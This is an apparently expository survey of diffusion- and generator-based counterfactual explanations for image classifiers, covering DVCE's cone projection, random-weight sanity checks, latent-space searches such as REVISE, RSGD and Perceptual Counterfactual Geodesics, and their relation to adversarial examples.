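A robust classifier's pictures only suggest what an ordinary one may rely on, so it would be simpler to have the ordinary classifier guide the search for a counterfactual image itself. In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) made this possible with a method called DVCE, which uses a diffusion model to keep the image realistic and a robust classifier to correct the ordinary classifier's gradients. They describe DVCE as the first method to produce counterfactual images for arbitrary classifiers on a task as hard as ImageNet.

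### How a classifier steers a diffusion model

A diffusion model works on mixtures of an image and random noise. The mixture at step t is

x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · noise

where x₀ is the clean image and a_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t rises. A network estimates the noise in x_t, and subtracting that estimate and rescaling gives a guess at the clean image. Suppose a_t is 0.64, a pixel's clean value is 0.5 and its noise is −1. The mixture is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.2. If the network estimates the noise as −0.9, its guess at the clean value is (−0.2 + 0.54)/0.8 = 0.425.

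These guesses are rough when the image is very noisy, so the model removes the noise gradually. At each step, it uses its guess to calculate the mean and variance of a distribution of slightly less noisy images, then draws one at random. DVCE divides the process into 200 steps but starts at step 100 with a half-noised version of the original photograph, which preserves much of its layout.

To steer the process towards "dog", DVCE shifts the average before each draw:

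new average = average + variance · (class direction − distance direction)

The class direction is the gradient of the log-probability of "dog", and the distance direction is the one that increases the l1 distance from the original. DVCE rescales both to fixed relative lengths so that the same settings work for different photographs and classifiers. Only the direction of the classifier's gradient therefore affects the picture, and a classifier that barely responds to changes in the image has as much influence as one that responds strongly.

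The diffusion model was trained without class labels, so the class information has to come from the classifiers. But an ordinary classifier is unreliable on noisy images. *GradCheck* (2024) reports one that was 99.2 per cent accurate on clean images but only 26.65 per cent on the noisy images a diffusion model produces at intermediate steps. A version trained on such noise reached 64.1 per cent. DVCE therefore gives the classifier the denoising network's estimate of the clean image, and calculates the gradient back through that network.

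Steering with the ordinary classifier alone is not enough. When Augustin and colleagues did this with a Swin Transformer, a photograph of a ladybird hardly changed, yet the classifier's confidence that it showed a weevil rose to 99 per cent. When they steered a photograph of a ringlet butterfly towards "monarch", the image again hardly changed, and confidence reached only 47 per cent.

One likely reason is that the ordinary classifier's gradient keeps changing direction. Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, compared gradients at neighbouring noise levels of the same image. Denoising the image first made an ordinary classifier's gradients much more stable, but still less stable than those of a classifier trained on noise. Steps in unrelated directions mostly cancel, so a hundred steps of length 1 typically cover a distance of about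 10, compared with 100 if they all go the same way. A distance of 10 can be enough to change an ordinary classifier's prediction without adding any recognizable feature to the image.

Another solution is to train a better classifier to guide the diffusion model. Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, adversarially trained a classifier on noisy images and used it to guide the generation of ImageNet pictures. FID improved from 2.97 to 2.85, and human raters preferred the results. This is a sensible way to generate pictures, but it doesn't help explain a classifier already in use.

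### The cone projection

DVCE keeps the ordinary classifier and combines its gradient with that of a robust one. Let v be the ordinary classifier's gradient and w the robust classifier's, both for the target class at the same image. The cone around v contains every direction within an angle α of v. If w is inside the cone, DVCE follows w. If not, it replaces w with its projection onto the edge of the cone:

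u = cos α · v/|v| + sin α · w⊥/|w⊥|

projection = (u·w) · u

Here w⊥ is the part of w perpendicular to v, and u is the direction on the edge of the cone nearest to w.

A small step of length s at an angle θ to v changes the ordinary classifier's log-probability by about s · |v| · cos θ. The cosine is positive below 90°, so every direction inside a cone around v with a half-angle α of less than 90° raises the ordinary classifier's score. Augustin and colleagues use α = 30°, so the projected direction raises the score at at least cos 30°, or 87 per cent, of the fastest possible rate.

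Suppose an image has only two values, a faint texture that people can't see and the length of the ears. The ordinary classifier's gradient for "dog" is v = (4, 0), so it currently responds only to the texture. The robust classifier's is w = (1, 3), so it responds mostly to the ears. The angle between them is about 72°, which puts w outside the cone. Its perpendicular part is (0, 3), so

u = 0.866 · (1, 0) + 0.5 · (0, 1) = (0.866, 0.5)

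Since u·w is about 2.37, the projection is about (2.05, 1.18). DVCE then rescales it, keeping its direction, (0.866, 0.5). A step of 0.1 in that direction raises the ordinary classifier's log-probability by about 0.35, compared with 0.40 for a step along v. Unlike a step along v, it also lengthens the ears.

Augustin and colleagues write that the projected direction always raises the ordinary classifier's score, but their formula gives a direction that lowers it when the gradients are more than 90° + α apart (120° here). For example, if w were (−3, 1), about 162° from v, then u·w would be negative and the projection would be about (−1.82, −1.05). The nearest point of the cone would then be its tip, so a true projection would give no step at all. The exception probably matters little in practice, because gradients in such high-dimensional spaces tend to be close to perpendicular.

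### What the original comparisons tested

Augustin and colleagues compared DVCE with Boreiko and colleagues' l1.5 search and with Blended Diffusion, an image-editing method they adapted. To stop methods from scoring well by leaving photographs unchanged, they divided the ImageNet classes into two groups, altered images from each group towards classes in the other, and compared the results with real photographs from the target class's group. Unaltered photographs have an FID of 41.5 on this test. Twenty researchers also judged the altered images for 44 cases.

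| | DVCE | l1.5 search | Blended Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| l2 distance from the original | 48 | 26 | 108 |
| Average confidence in the target | 93.2% | 94.5% | 82.5% |
| FID | 17.6 | 25.6 | 27.9 |
| Judged to have meaningful target features | 62.0% | 48.4% | 38.7% |
| Judged realistic | 34.7% | 24.6% | 52.2% |
| Judged subtle but understandable | 45.0% | 50.6% | 31.0% |

Blended Diffusion scored highest for realism partly because viewers could call an image realistic even if it showed nothing of the target class. DVCE scored highest for meaningful features, though its images were almost twice as far from the originals as the l1.5 images.

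These numbers don't measure how well the cone projection works, because the classifier in every comparison was the robust ResNet-50 from Boreiko and colleagues, which needs no helper. For ordinary classifiers, the paper's evidence is a set of example pictures made for a Swin Transformer, a ConvNeXt and an EfficientNet, with that ResNet-50 as the helper.

Some of those pictures suggest that the ordinary classifier affects the result. Altering images towards "Granny Smith" with the robust ResNet-50 again produced marks that looked like text, but the marks did not appear when the same network served as the helper for the Swin Transformer and the ConvNeXt. Replacing that helper with either of two other robust networks also changed the pictures little, no more than a new random seed did. This second result is weaker evidence, because robust networks trained on the same photographs may produce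 similar pictures.

When the cone's angle α was 15° or less, the pictures often contained no features of the target class, but they all contained some at 30° or more. When w is outside the cone, the helper's component of the step is sin α times the step's length, which is 26 per cent of the length at 15° and 50 per cent at 30°. The features therefore appeared as the helper's contribution grew. Augustin and colleagues chose 30° to stay close to the gradient of the classifier they were explaining.

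### A classifier that has learned nothing

A more direct test is to randomise the classifier's weights, which erases what it has learned, and check whether the explanation changes. If it stays the same, it is probably generic and tells us little about the model. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, traces the idea to Adebayo and colleagues in 2018.

Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, included such a network in a systematic evaluation of DVCE. They used seven classifiers:

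- the robust ResNet-50, which was also the helper for all the others
- AlexNet, an early and fairly small network
- a classifier built on a U-Net, trained on noisy images
- ConvNeXt and a Swin Transformer, both over 87 per cent accurate on ImageNet
- SimCLR, which learned its features without labels
- a network with AlexNet's design and random weights

The main comparison used 50 photographs from each of six classes, with a related target for each class, such as "leopard" for cheetahs. Väth and colleagues recorded how often the explained classifier gave the altered image the target label. As a stand-in for human judges, they also ran the other trained classifiers, except SimCLR, on the same images. An altered cheetah photograph is probably an adversarial example if only the explained classifier labels it a leopard, but it has probably gained leopard-like features if the others do too.

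They then repeated the test without the cone projection, steering with the explained classifier alone. The table gives the share of images with the target label, and the ranges span the results from different judges. The figures without the helper come from subtracting the changes Väth and colleagues report from the figures with it.

| Classifier explained | Its own label, with helper | Judges' labels, with helper | Its own label, without | Judges' labels, without |
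|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 84% | 66–76% | 84% | 65–76% |
| AlexNet | 99% | 32–43% | 98% | 3–10% |
| Noise-trained U-Net | 99% | 36–57% | 95% | 5–30% |
| ConvNeXt | 95% | 28–54% | 83% | 1–20% |
| Swin Transformer | 90% | 30–64% | 71% | 1–28% |
| SimCLR | 45% | 7–20% | 57% | 1–3% |
| Random weights | 0% | 14–23% | 0% | 0–4% |

The random network never gave an image the target label, but the judges found the target class in 14 to 23 per cent of the images made to explain that network. The network's gradient contains no information about leopards, and the diffusion model received no information about the target. When Väth and colleagues removed the robust classifier, the figure fell to between 0 and 4 per cent. The leopard features must therefore have come from the robust classifier's gradient, which is also their explanation.

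This is expected from the geometry of the cone. A random network's gradient is almost certainly nearly perpendicular to the robust classifier's, so with a 30° cone, each step has a component in the robust classifier's direction that is half the step's length, whatever the other network has learned. Rescaling hides how weakly the random network responds to the image.

The result is limited because the judges were other ImageNet classifiers, not people. The figures also varied a lot between source classes, with standard deviations of 11 to 16 percentage points. For less closely related targets, the judges detected the target class in only 5 to 8 per cent of the random network's images, so the helper alone doesn't reliably turn an image of one class into an image of any other.

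The explained classifier still seems to contribute something that a random network can't. With ConvNeXt as the judge, 64 per cent of the images made with the Swin Transformer and the helper showed the target class. The figure was 17 per cent for the random network with the helper and 28 per cent for the Swin Transformer without it, so the combination did better than the two added together. But the gap is small with the robust ResNet-50 as the judge. The random network scored 21 per cent, and AlexNet, the U-Net, ConvNeXt and the Swin Transformer scored 28 to 36 per cent.

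Väth and colleagues propose rejecting any image to which the explained classifier doesn't assign the target label. This is a sensible minimum and would discard every picture made for the random network, but it wouldn't show where the visible features in the remaining images came from. An invisible change can flip an ordinary classifier's label while the leopard's spots come from the helper.

Later checks have used the same idea on related methods. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes an image editor that exaggerates whatever a chosen part of a network responds to, without a robust helper. The paper tested the editor by randomising more and more of the network's layers. Edits that had moved a photograph of a junco towards a chosen bird class drifted towards seemingly random targets, and eventually stopped changing the image. The editor therefore passed, although the check used one photograph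 and the result was judged by eye.

### What a rising score guarantees

The best defence of DVCE is that every projected direction raises the ordinary classifier's score, at no less than 87 per cent of the fastest possible rate, except when the two classifiers' gradients point in nearly opposite directions. The robust classifier may therefore introduce a leopard's spots, but it can't push the image in a direction that lowers the ordinary classifier's leopard score.

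This is true, but it guarantees less than it seems to. In the two-value example, a step of 0.1 changed the texture by 0.087 and the ears by 0.05. The ordinary classifier's log-probability rose by about 0.35, entirely because of the texture, although the longer ears were the only visible change.

The same is true whenever w is outside the cone. DVCE then takes only w⊥ from the helper, and w⊥ is perpendicular to the ordinary classifier's gradient by construction, so for a small enough step it doesn't affect that classifier's score. The score rises because the step also contains v, and it would rise just as much with any other perpendicular change in place of w⊥, including one that had nothing to do with dogs.

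Over many steps, the helper's changes can start to affect the ordinary classifier's output. Once the ears are somewhat longer, the classifier's gradient may be different, and further changes to the ears may affect the label. The evaluation by Väth and colleagues suggests that this happens. Adding the helper raised the share of images that got the target label from 83 to 95 per cent for ConvNeXt and from 71 to 90 per cent for the Swin Transformer. If these classifiers were unaffected by the helper's changes, the share should have fallen slightly, because the helper takes up part of each step. For SimCLR the share did fall, from 57 to 45 per cent, perhaps because its gradients differed strongly from the robust classifier's.

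It is harder to say how much of a finished picture comes from the ordinary classifier. In *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) measured the angle between the two gradients while making DVCE images from 100 photographs. The angle was over 60° in about 97.7 per cent of cases, so DVCE almost always used a direction on the edge of the cone. They also made pictures with the robust classifier alone and found that these looked much like the DVCE pictures. They conclude that the ordinary classifier has a limited effect and that the changes can't be attributed to it alone.

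The pictures are better evidence for this than the angles. At the edge of a 30° cone, the ordinary classifier's gradient still makes up three quarters of the step's squared length, but its contributions may mostly cancel over many steps if its direction keeps changing. Suppose each of a hundred steps of length 1 has a component of 0.87 in the ordinary classifier's direction and 0.5 in the helper's. If the ordinary classifier's direction is unrelated from step to step and the helper's stays the same, the ordinary classifier's contributions add up to about 8.7 and the helper's to 50. Real gradients are less extreme, but the example shows how a helper with the smaller share of every step could account for most of the change to the image.

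### Legible or faithful

Anyone explaining an ordinary classifier with an altered image therefore faces a conflict between faithfulness and legibility. Following the classifier's own gradient gives a result that is faithful in one sense, because the direction of change comes from that classifier alone, but the result is usually an adversarial example that people can't interpret. A helper model can replace the illegible directions with legible ones, but the result may then leave out exactly what the classifier relies on. Ilyas and colleagues had predicted this conflict for any network that uses patterns people can't see.

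The conflict is more serious because illegible directions are not only noise. Some probably are, as Nakkiran's examples that fooled only one network suggest, but the relabelling experiment showed that other invisible patterns carry real information about the class. Augustin and colleagues treat illegible directions as noise when they describe the cone projection as a way to reduce the noise in an ordinary classifier's gradient. The projection cannot separate noise from information in these directions, because the robust classifier has learned to ignore both.

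Checking whether the label flips doesn't resolve the dilemma either. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) shows three methods turning a handwritten 9 into a 7. The classifier is very confident in the new label each time, but the three images look very different, and one looks like an adversarial example. The method with the most readable result uses a second, generative model in its search, so its explanation doesn't depend only on the classifier. All three images flip the label, so checking for a flip can't show which is the most faithful.

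Väth and colleagues interpret the low agreement between classifiers more favourably. They argue that if DVCE changes ConvNeXt's prediction to the target class but few other classifiers also predict that class, the method has exposed ConvNeXt's reliance on features that don't define the class, and users should trust ConvNeXt less. That is a fair conclusion about ConvNeXt's fragility, but an ordinary attack would also have revealed it. A user still doesn't learn which features ConvNeXt relies on, and the visible ones are the least certain to be among them, since the robust classifier may have added them.

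The same problem affects the ImageNet findings from DVCE. Images altered towards "bee" gained flowers but no bee, and images altered towards "tiger cat" gained the face of a tiger. Both changes make sense, because many training photographs of bees are mostly flowers, and some of the "tiger cat" photographs show tigers. Augustin and colleagues found both features, to varying degrees, with the ConvNeXt and the Swin Transformer, but they also found them with the robust ResNet-50, which was the helper. The pictures are good evidence of a problem with the training photographs, but weaker evidence that the two ordinary classifiers use the flowers.

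Researchers soon looked for ways to remove the robust classifier, as in *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023), but most of these methods rely more heavily on the diffusion model. A simple control for DVCE would be to generate each picture twice from the same random seed, once with the ordinary classifier and once with a random network in its place. If the flowers appear both times, they are not evidence that the ordinary classifier associates flowers with bees.

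## Searching inside a generator's latent space

DVCE uses two classifiers to steer changes to an image and a generative model to help clean them up. An older approach searches only among images the generator can make. It changes an image's latent code z until the classifier's label for the generated image G(z) changes. Zhao and colleagues' attack and C-CHVAE do this too, but they draw codes at random, while this approach follows gradients. If the generator makes only realistic faces, the search should be unable to add the faint noise that fools classifiers.

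The original photograph's latent code comes from an encoder E or, for some GANs, from a separate search. Both methods usually lose some information, so G(E(x)) is only roughly x. *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models* (Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues, 2024) includes a celebrity photograph whose GAN reconstruction garbles an arm before the counterfactual search begins.

### REVISE

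Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, moved Wachter and colleagues' weighted sum into latent space. Their method, REVISE, looks for the code that minimises

ℓ(f(G(z)), t) + λ · d(x, G(z))

where ℓ is small when the classifier f gives G(z) the target label t. The search starts at E(x), takes small steps against the gradient with respect to z, and stops when the label flips. The distance d compares the images themselves, unlike in C-CHVAE, which compares codes.

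REVISE was meant for people refused credit, but its generator doesn't guarantee that its suggestions are possible. One client's largest bill in the past six months was 2,240 and the latest was 2,050. For a neural network classifier, REVISE proposed a largest bill of about 1,549 and a latest bill of about 2,060, but the largest bill can't be smaller than the latest. Joshi and colleagues point out this contradiction and suggest that a search with explicit constraints on the record could avoid it.

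Their test on faces is more encouraging. They trained two hair-colour classifiers on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The first learned from the standard training set, in which most blond people are labelled female. For the second, they selected photographs so that every black-haired person was labelled male and every blond person female. They then used REVISE with the same autoencoder to change people's hair colour for each classifier, and a third network judged whether the person's apparent gender had changed too. It changed in 17 per cent of the edits for the first classifier and 43 per cent for the second. (The paper's appendix swaps the descriptions of the two classifiers, but the second one's lower accuracy, 91.6 against 99.3 per cent, fits the version in the main text.)

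The autoencoder was the same in both cases, so the gap of 26 percentage points must come from the classifiers. That is good evidence that a latent search can expose what a classifier relies on. The 17 per cent is harder to interpret because it may reflect the first classifier, whose training photographs were also unbalanced, or the autoencoder, which was trained on the same photographs and may generate blond women more readily than blond men.

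### Why latent steps favour realistic changes

Dombrowski and colleagues drop the distance term and follow the target's probability alone:

z ← z + η · ∇_z f_t(G(z))

Here η is the step size and f_t is the probability of the target class. The search stops at a chosen confidence, 99 per cent in most of their experiments. Only the starting point keeps the result near the original.

Dombrowski and colleagues prefer to use a normalizing flow as the generator. This is an invertible network whose code has as many numbers as the image. Each image has exactly one code, so encoding loses no information. The method is called "diffeomorphic counterfactuals" because a flow is a diffeomorphism, a smooth map with a smooth inverse. Flows need a lot of memory for large images, so Dombrowski and colleagues also use autoencoders and GANs, for which the theory holds only approximately.

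A flow can produce any image at all, including a cat with adversarial noise on it. Restricting the search to images the generator can make therefore achieves nothing here, and any protection has to come from the direction of the steps. By the chain rule, a small latent step changes the image by about

η · J Jᵀ · ∇_x f_t

where J, the Jacobian, records how much each pixel value moves when each number in the code moves. An ordinary pixel search would change the image by η · ∇_x f_t. The factor J Jᵀ is the only difference, and it stretches some directions and shrinks others.

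Classifier B from the earlier example illustrates the effect of the factor J Jᵀ. It scores animals by their first value plus 100 times their second, although the second value stays within about 0.001 of zero for real animals. A generator for these animals could be G(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, 0.001 · z₂), so that ordinary codes between −1 and 1 cover the second value's range. The pixel gradient is (1, 100). Multiplying it by J Jᵀ keeps the first entry unchanged and scales the second by 0.001², or one millionth, so the latent step moves the image in the direction (1, 0.0001).

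Starting from a cat at (−1, 0), the latent search reaches B's decision boundary at about (−0.01, 0.0001), roughly halfway to the dogs. The pixel search crossed it by pushing the second value to 0.01, ten times further than real animals go. The latent search gives almost the same result for classifier A, which ignores the second value. It therefore does not reveal B's fragility, but it does show fairly accurately how B classifies real animals.

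In general, latent codes have a fixed spread of about 1 in every direction. If real images vary by only a small amount δ in some direction, a well-trained flow has to squeeze that spread into a width of δ. J is then about δ in that direction, and J Jᵀ is about δ². Dombrowski and colleagues prove that this factor goes to zero as δ does, provided the flow fits the data well. For autoencoders and GANs, their proof needs the stronger assumption that the generator can make every real image.

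They checked this on points along a helix, a one-dimensional curve in three-dimensional space, where the distance to the data manifold is easy to calculate. Across 1,000 successful searches, the median distance from the curve was 2.34 for searches in the input space and 0.01 for searches in the flow's latent space.

On images, the latent search turned handwritten 4s into 9s by closing the gap at the top, turned dark hair blond, and enlarged the heart in chest X-rays. Dombrowski and colleagues used support vector machines, a simpler kind of classifier, as stand-ins for human judges. These gave the target label to the latent-search images significantly more often than to ordinary adversarial examples. The ten real images nearest to each latent-search image also belonged to the target class more often than those nearest to each ordinary adversarial example. However, the stand-in classifiers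 were not very reliable, and the one for X-rays was right only 70 per cent of the time.

REVISE reduces to the same update when λ is zero. With a larger λ, the images stayed closer to the originals, but the support vector machine gave them the target label less often. That makes sense if the distance is measured in pixels, because a pixel distance again favors small changes that flip the label without altering what people see.

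### Counterfactual Attacks

Goldwasser and Hooker's Counterfactual Attacks, from *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, uses the same update with any off-the-shelf generator with a compact latent space. They regard the search as an adversarial attack along the data manifold. They prioritized ease of use over image quality, so they did not compare the method with a wide range of others.

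Their main addition is a set of scores that describe the change in words. For an attribute a, such as "smiling", a separate model g_a estimates how strongly each image shows it, and the score is

[g_a(x′) − g_a(x)] / (range of a)

If the estimated probability of a smile rises from 0.1 to 0.8, "smiling" scores 0.7. Averaging the scores over many images, with the sign reversed for changes in the opposite direction, summarises the classifier's behaviour without the need to look through hundreds of pictures. But the scores only measure how the pictures changed, so a high score doesn't prove that the classifier uses that attribute. If a generator tends to add lipstick whenever it adds a smile, lipstick will score highly even if the classifier ignores it.

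In one of their examples, the generator affected the result even before the search began. A digit classifier misclassified a handwritten 6 as a 0, giving 6 a probability of 15 per cent. Encoding and decoding the image raised that to 27 per cent, and 1,000 search steps then raised it to 70 per cent. The autoencoder's reconstruction of the digit therefore accounted for more than a fifth of the total rise.

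### Curved latent spaces

Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024) object in *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* that plain latent steps can still leave the data. A flow can stretch and bend its Gaussian distribution of codes but can't tear a hole in it, so if the real data have a hole, some ordinary codes must land inside it. On an artificial curved surface with its centre removed, the flow's search paths went straight through the gap, as did plain steps in the latent space of a variational autoencoder.

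Their remedy is to make such steps expensive. For each code, their decoder gives an average output μ(z) and an uncertainty σ(z), which they design to grow rapidly away from the codes of the training data. The cost of a small latent step depends on the matrix

M = J_μᵀ J_μ + J_σᵀ J_σ

The first part measures how much the output changes and the second how much the uncertainty changes. A rule for length that varies from place to place like this is called a Riemannian metric. The update becomes

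r = M⁻¹ · ∇_z loss, then z ← z − η · r/|r|

Multiplying by M⁻¹ turns the search away from directions in which M is large, such as those in which the uncertainty rises steeply. Pegios and colleagues call this method RSGD. A variant, RSGD-C, measures changes in the generator's output by how much they alter the activations in the last hidden layer of the classifier being explained.

Pegios and colleagues tested the methods on tables of personal data. On the Adult income dataset, 100 plain latent steps flipped 99 per cent of predictions, but the altered records were an average of 0.33 from the nearest real one. RSGD flipped 96 per cent, at an average distance of 0.06. Some of that gap arose because plain steps went further past the decision boundary, but RSGD still had an advantage at equal confidence. On a credit dataset, RSGD reduced the average distance only from 0.026 to 0.021, and it flipped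 92 per cent of predictions, compared with 100 per cent for plain steps.

Those latent codes had only five numbers, and Pegios and colleagues say that existing ways of estimating the uncertainty work only in low-dimensional spaces. This matters because the method may do harm without it. With the first part of M alone, the change in the image becomes

J (JᵀJ)⁻¹ Jᵀ · ∇_x f_t

which is simply the pixel gradient with everything the generator can't draw removed. The toy generator for cats and dogs can draw changes in both values, so nothing is removed and the step is (1, 100) again, which leads straight back to the adversarial example. M⁻¹ has cancelled the shrinking that protected Dombrowski and colleagues' search. A generator with a short code still blocks most harmful directions, but it gets no further help with the ones it can draw.

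### Realistic images that are still misclassified

A search that stays on the manifold can still end at an animal the classifier mislabels. Suppose classifier C scores an animal by adding its first value to 2,000 times its second. With the same toy generator, the latent gradient is (1, 2), and the nearest code that reaches the boundary gives the animal (−0.8, 0.0004). Its second value is ordinary for a real animal, and its first is still close to that of a typical cat. Just past this point, C classifies a realistic cat as a dog.

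The factor J Jᵀ shrank the second direction by a million, as the theory requires. This didn't help because C is so sensitive to the second value that even normal variation in it can determine the label. C also misclassifies any typical real cat whose second value is above 0.0005, so the search has found a mistake that C makes on ordinary data.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele found the same connection in real networks. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018), they confirmed that regular adversarial examples leave the data manifold. They also found adversarial examples on the manifold, even when they had to approximate it with a generator that combines a variational autoencoder and a GAN. Networks that resisted these on-manifold examples also generalised better to new images, and training on such examples improved generalisation. On-manifold adversarial examples are thus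 much like ordinary test errors, except that they are found by deliberate search.

Stutz and colleagues add that robustness to regular adversarial examples and good generalisation don't necessarily conflict. The two do conflict in a toy model by Tsipras and colleagues. The results are compatible because the toy model's fragile features carry real information and attacks on it can leave the manifold.

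Song and colleagues went further in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) by not starting from an original image. According to Dombrowski and colleagues, Song's team searched the latent space of a class-conditional GAN for adversarial examples and checked the results with human observers. The human checks were essential because an image made from scratch has no original whose label it could keep. Without an original, the image also can't be a counterfactual, however realistic it is.

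These results show that lying on the manifold is not what separates counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples. Dombrowski and colleagues treat it as the main difference, and Vaeth and colleagues build it into their definitions. Requiring realism is useful because it excludes the standard invisible attack, but it can't show that the new label is right. High accuracy can't show this either, because the search looks for a nearby realistic image with a different label rather than sampling realistic images at random. A classifier's few mistakes may be closer to the original image than any genuine member of the target class. Dombrowski and colleagues' blond-hair classifier, for example, was wrong on about 6 per cent of test photographs, so there are many errors a search could find.

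### Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics

Zaher and colleagues accept that realism isn't enough to separate adversarial examples from counterfactual explanations, but they disagree with Browne and Swift by arguing that a suitable distance can. They call their method Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics (PCG). A geodesic is a shortest path on a curved surface.

They take the distance from a ResNet-50 that was adversarially trained on ImageNet with an l2 budget of 3. The cost of a small change v to an image is

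Σ over layers k of |J_k v|² / N_k

where J_k v is the resulting change in the output of layer k, and N_k is the number of values in that output, so that large layers don't dominate. The layers range from the first to the last stage of the network. The robust network only measures distance. The classifier to be explained is a different, ordinary network.

PCG searches for a whole path of images, whose codes run from z₀ to z_T, with T usually 10. It gives each path an energy:

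E = (T/2) · Σ over steps i, Σ over layers k of |h_k(G(z_{i+1})) − h_k(G(z_i))|² / N_k

Here h_k is the output of layer k. Squaring the differences favours short paths with even steps. If a single feature goes from 0 to 1 in two steps, equal steps of 0.5 have an energy of 0.5, while steps of 0.9 and 0.1 have an energy of 0.82.

The search has two phases. To turn a cat into a dog, phase 1 fixes one end of the path at the cat and the other at the code of an arbitrary real photograph of a dog. It then spends 200 steps adjusting the images in between to lower the energy. Phase 2 lets the dog end move and spends 300 steps minimising

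E + λ · ℓ(f(G(z_T)), dog)

The energy pulls the endpoint back towards the cat, and the second term keeps the classifier's label at "dog". The weight λ starts at 0.0001. Every 50 steps, the program multiplies λ by five and searches the path for the image closest to the cat that the classifier already labels "dog". It makes that image the new endpoint and fills in the shortened path with new intermediate images.

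The schedule for λ was important. With λ fixed at 0.0001, only 37 per cent of the endpoints still had the target label after 300 steps, because the energy had moved the others back into the original class. With a growing λ, 95 per cent kept the target label.

### Results on animal faces

Zaher and colleagues compared PCG with the earlier latent methods on AFHQ, a set of photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals. They used ordinary VGG-19 classifiers and gave every method the same StyleGAN2 generator, encoder and number of steps.

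Three of their measures are robust FID, robust LPIPS and the semantic margin. Robust FID is FID computed with a robust network's features instead of the usual ones. Robust LPIPS also uses a robust network's features, to compare each altered image with its original. The semantic margin is the altered image's average distance to the 16 closest training images from other classes, minus its average distance to the 16 closest from the target class. A positive margin means that the image of the "dog" is closer to real dogs than to other animals.

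| Method | Predictions flipped | FID | Robust FID | Robust LPIPS | Semantic margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 98% | 18.5 | 50.1 | 0.67 | −0.48 |
| Dombrowski and colleagues' update | 92% | 23.5 | 46.7 | 0.79 | −0.14 |
| RSGD | 96% | 12.9 | 37.8 | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| RSGD-C | 94% | 12.7 | 28.3 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| PCG | 95% | 8.3 | 9.1 | 0.17 | 0.74 |

The flip rate is nearly useless for telling these methods apart. REVISE flipped the most predictions but had the worst semantic margin, so its "dogs" were on average closer to real animals of other classes. It also had the smallest l2 distance in pixels (0.73, compared with 1.14 for PCG), as expected, since it penalises pixel distance.

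The size of PCG's lead is less certain. An appendix to the same paper reports a semantic margin of 0.42 and a robust FID of 7.1 for what appears to be the same set-up. Even 0.42 is far above the other methods' margins, but the large gap between the two tables makes the exact figures doubtful.

The measures most favourable to PCG are also similar to what it optimises, since both are distances in robust networks' features. Zaher and colleagues avoided the most direct circularity by using a separate robust network, an Inception-V3, for the semantic margin. Distances in two robust networks may still match each other better than either matches human judgement, and nobody asked people which animal they saw. PCG also leads on ordinary FID, so its advantage isn't purely an artefact, but there it beats RSGD-C by 8.3 to 12.7 instead of 9.1 to 28.3.

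The competing methods were also at a disadvantage. They all started from the cat, while PCG started with a real dog at the other end of its path. Because StyleGAN2 has no built-in estimate of uncertainty, the versions of RSGD in this comparison also lacked the σ term that Pegios and colleagues relied on to keep the search near the data. RSGD's poor results on images are therefore weak evidence about the full method.

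### Can a distance draw the line?

The metric proposed by Zaher and colleagues penalizes a change by the amount it alters the robust network's features. Changes along the brittle directions that robust training suppresses barely alter those features, so the metric penalizes them lightly, although Zaher and colleagues say it penalizes them heavily.

Suppose the robust features respond with a strength of 3 to the length of a cat's ears and 0.1 to a faint texture. Changing the ears by 0.5 gives a squared distance of (3 × 0.5)² = 2.25, while changing the texture by 0.5 gives (0.1 × 0.5)² = 0.0025. If the ordinary classifier relies on the texture, the label flip with the smallest distance changes the texture and leaves the ears alone. Freiesleben's doubt about distances that match human judgement fully applies here.

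So something else probably keeps PCG away from adversarial examples. The generator may be unable to draw most of the faint patterns that this distance would count as small changes. The starting point probably matters too, because PCG starts from a real dog and works back towards the cat. It may therefore settle on a recognisable dog without reaching an invisible change that is closer to the cat under this distance. In that case, its success depends on the search not finding the true minimum of its objective.

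Zaher and colleagues also tested a distance built from only the early and middle layers of the robust network, which mostly capture low-level structure. PCG still had a robust FID of 12.2 and a semantic margin of 0.31, better than every competing method. They take this as a sign that the approach doesn't depend on a particular choice of features. It also suggests that much of PCG's advantage comes from the path search and its starting point. Running the same two-phase search from the same dog images, but with pixel distance or an ordinary network's features, would show how much the robust distance adds. Zaher and colleagues compared these distances for paths between two fixed images, and the robust distance gave visibly smoother transitions, but that task is easier because both ends are already real photographs.

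The choice of starting dog seems to matter little. When Zaher and colleagues ran the search from 15 different dogs for each cat, the results differed from one another only about a fifth as much as two random dog photographs do. But every search started from a real dog, so the test can't show what would happen without one.

PCG only partly answers Browne and Swift. It shows that a latent search for an ordinary classifier can produce images that robust networks place among real members of the target class, but it doesn't show that the distance is responsible. Even if it were, Browne and Swift could reply that a distance taken from a network trained on labelled photographs already contains much of what people mean by "cat" and "dog". Such a distance would support their view that meaning separates adversarial examples from counterfactual explanations, but it would refute their claim that no distance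 could capture that meaning.

The explained classifier also has a fairly small role in PCG. It has no effect on phase 1, where the path depends only on the generator, the robust network and the two photographs. In phase 2 it determines which images count as dogs and slightly shifts the endpoint. Zaher and colleagues show results for two other classifiers, a ResNet-18 and a DenseNet-121, and in both cases the ears, muzzle and fur changed while the pose and background stayed the same. This may be because the classifiers rely on the same features, or because the path started from a real dog, and real dogs differ from cats in their ears, muzzles and fur.

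## Using a diffusion model to make an attack visible

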